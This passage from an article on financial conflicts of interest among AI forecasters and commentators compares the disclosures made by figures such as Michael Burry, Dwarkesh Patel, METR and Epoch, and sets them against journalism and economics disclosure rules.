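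Sceptics have financial stakes too. Michael Burry, the investor to whom Duncan compared Aschenbrenner, was betting against AI stocks in the autumn of 2025. His firm's filing listed puts on 5 million Palantir shares and 1 million Nvidia shares, with notional values of $912 million and $187 million respectively. After headlines described a bet of about a billion dollars, Burry explained that the Palantir puts had cost only $9.2 million, or $1.84 a share, and gave him the right to sell at $50 in 2027. Aschenbrenner has not published the cost, strike price or expiry date of his Nvidia puts.

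Burry then ended his firm's registration with the SEC, began returning outside investors' money and started a paid newsletter. In it he argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by overestimating how long AI chips would last. If readers believed him and sold, his puts could gain value. Burry had the same conflict of interest as Aschenbrenner, but in the opposite direction, though he lost the performance fees on outside money. Now that he manages mostly his own money, readers depend more on what he chooses to tell them.

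Patel, who shared an office with Aschenbrenner and conducted his first long interview about the fund, also invests. Mechanize named him as a backer in April 2025, the same month he released his interview with two of its founders. Its other investors included Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, as well as Patrick Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who had all backed Aschenbrenner's fund. Patel therefore has financial and personal ties to several of the people he interviews. He has no widely known written policy on such investments, but may disclose them case by case.

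### The disclosures side by side

In the last column, "none known" means only that no public rule is known. Any of these people or organisations may follow a private one.

| Forecaster | Stake | Where a reader would learn of it | Limits on personal trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI and chip stocks, contracts with AI companies | Its funding page | None known |
| Founders of Mechanize | Their own company | Its launch announcement | None known |
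| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI equity, as of May 2024 | His public comments and press coverage | None known |
| METR | Free use of companies' models | Its website and individual reports | Conflict policy, and a warning about prediction markets |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Grants, largely from Open Philanthropy | Its working paper and the funder's grant pages | None known |
| Holden Karnofsky | Job at Anthropic, and his wife's interests in Anthropic and OpenAI | Notes in his articles | None known beyond any rules for Anthropic staff |
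| James van Geelen, Citrini | AI stocks in the firm's portfolio | Paid portfolio page and interviews | None known |
| Alap Shah | AI assistant company | Press coverage | None known |
| Michael Burry | Puts on Nvidia and Palantir in 2025 | A quarterly filing and his own posts | None known |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Investment in Mechanize | The company's launch announcement | None known |

Aschenbrenner's disclosures of individual shareholdings compare well with those of most of these forecasters, mainly because the law requires his fund to file them. He does worse than Karnofsky at disclosing his financial interests alongside his arguments.

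### Journalists and economists

Newsrooms have traditionally preferred to ban conflicts of interest. The New York Times' ethics handbook bars reporters from owning shares in companies they regularly cover. Its business journalists also may not sell short, trade options, or buy and sell the same share within three months. A fund like Aschenbrenner's could hardly operate under these rules.

In 2012, this caution extended to a bet on which Nate Silver could lose money but not make any. He challenged the television host Joe Scarborough, who had called the presidential race a toss-up, to a bet in which the loser would give $1,000 to the Red Cross. The newspaper's public editor, Margaret Sullivan, objected that the offer helped critics who wanted to portray Silver as a partisan trying to influence the election. Tabarrok thought the bet would show readers that Silver believed his forecast, while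 Sullivan worried that it would make them think he wanted a particular result, and both could be right.

The AI news site Transformer similarly bars reporters with a significant conflict of interest from directly covering the company concerned. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* gives the example of a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company. Under that rule, Aschenbrenner could not cover Anthropic even if he sold all his shares.

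Some newsletter writers have moved the other way. In *Policy Change*, Kim, who writes a technology newsletter, drops a ban on buying individual American technology stocks after missing large gains on companies the newsletter had recommended. Kim now promises to disclose any position in a company an article covers, and thinks readers will find this useful "as a measure of conviction". This is the sincerity argument again, and the research on Seeking Alpha suggests many readers will accept it, so a disclosure meant to warn them may instead make the recommendation more persuasive.

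Hunterbrook Media goes further and works alongside a hedge fund that trades on its reporting. Its *Congress Releases Confidential Files Detailing Requests by AMD and Nvidia* (2026) states at the top that the fund, Hunterbrook Capital, is short AMD and long a group of comparable companies, so it gains if AMD falls relative to them. The notice doesn't give the size of the bet or how long the fund planned to keep it, and it warns that positions may change at any time. It is still far more useful than a general statement that a writer invests in AI.

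Since 2012 the American Economic Association has required authors in its journals to name any interested party that has paid them at least $10,000 in the previous three years, along with relevant positions they hold in companies or advocacy groups. The rule also covers partners and close relatives. Authors must say whether anyone had the right to review the paper before it circulated, and if a confidentiality agreement covers their funding, they must say that it exists. Under this rule, Epoch would have had to mention the agreement behind FrontierMath from the start, and METR's disclosure of Anthropic's veto would have been required.

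The same rule would have required Aschenbrenner to disclose his new firm alongside the argument in his essays, rather than only on an "About" page and in an interview. But the rule covers payments and positions in organisations, and doesn't require authors to list their shares. It also applies when a paper is submitted, so an author who started buying shares five months later, as his fund did, would have had nothing to add.
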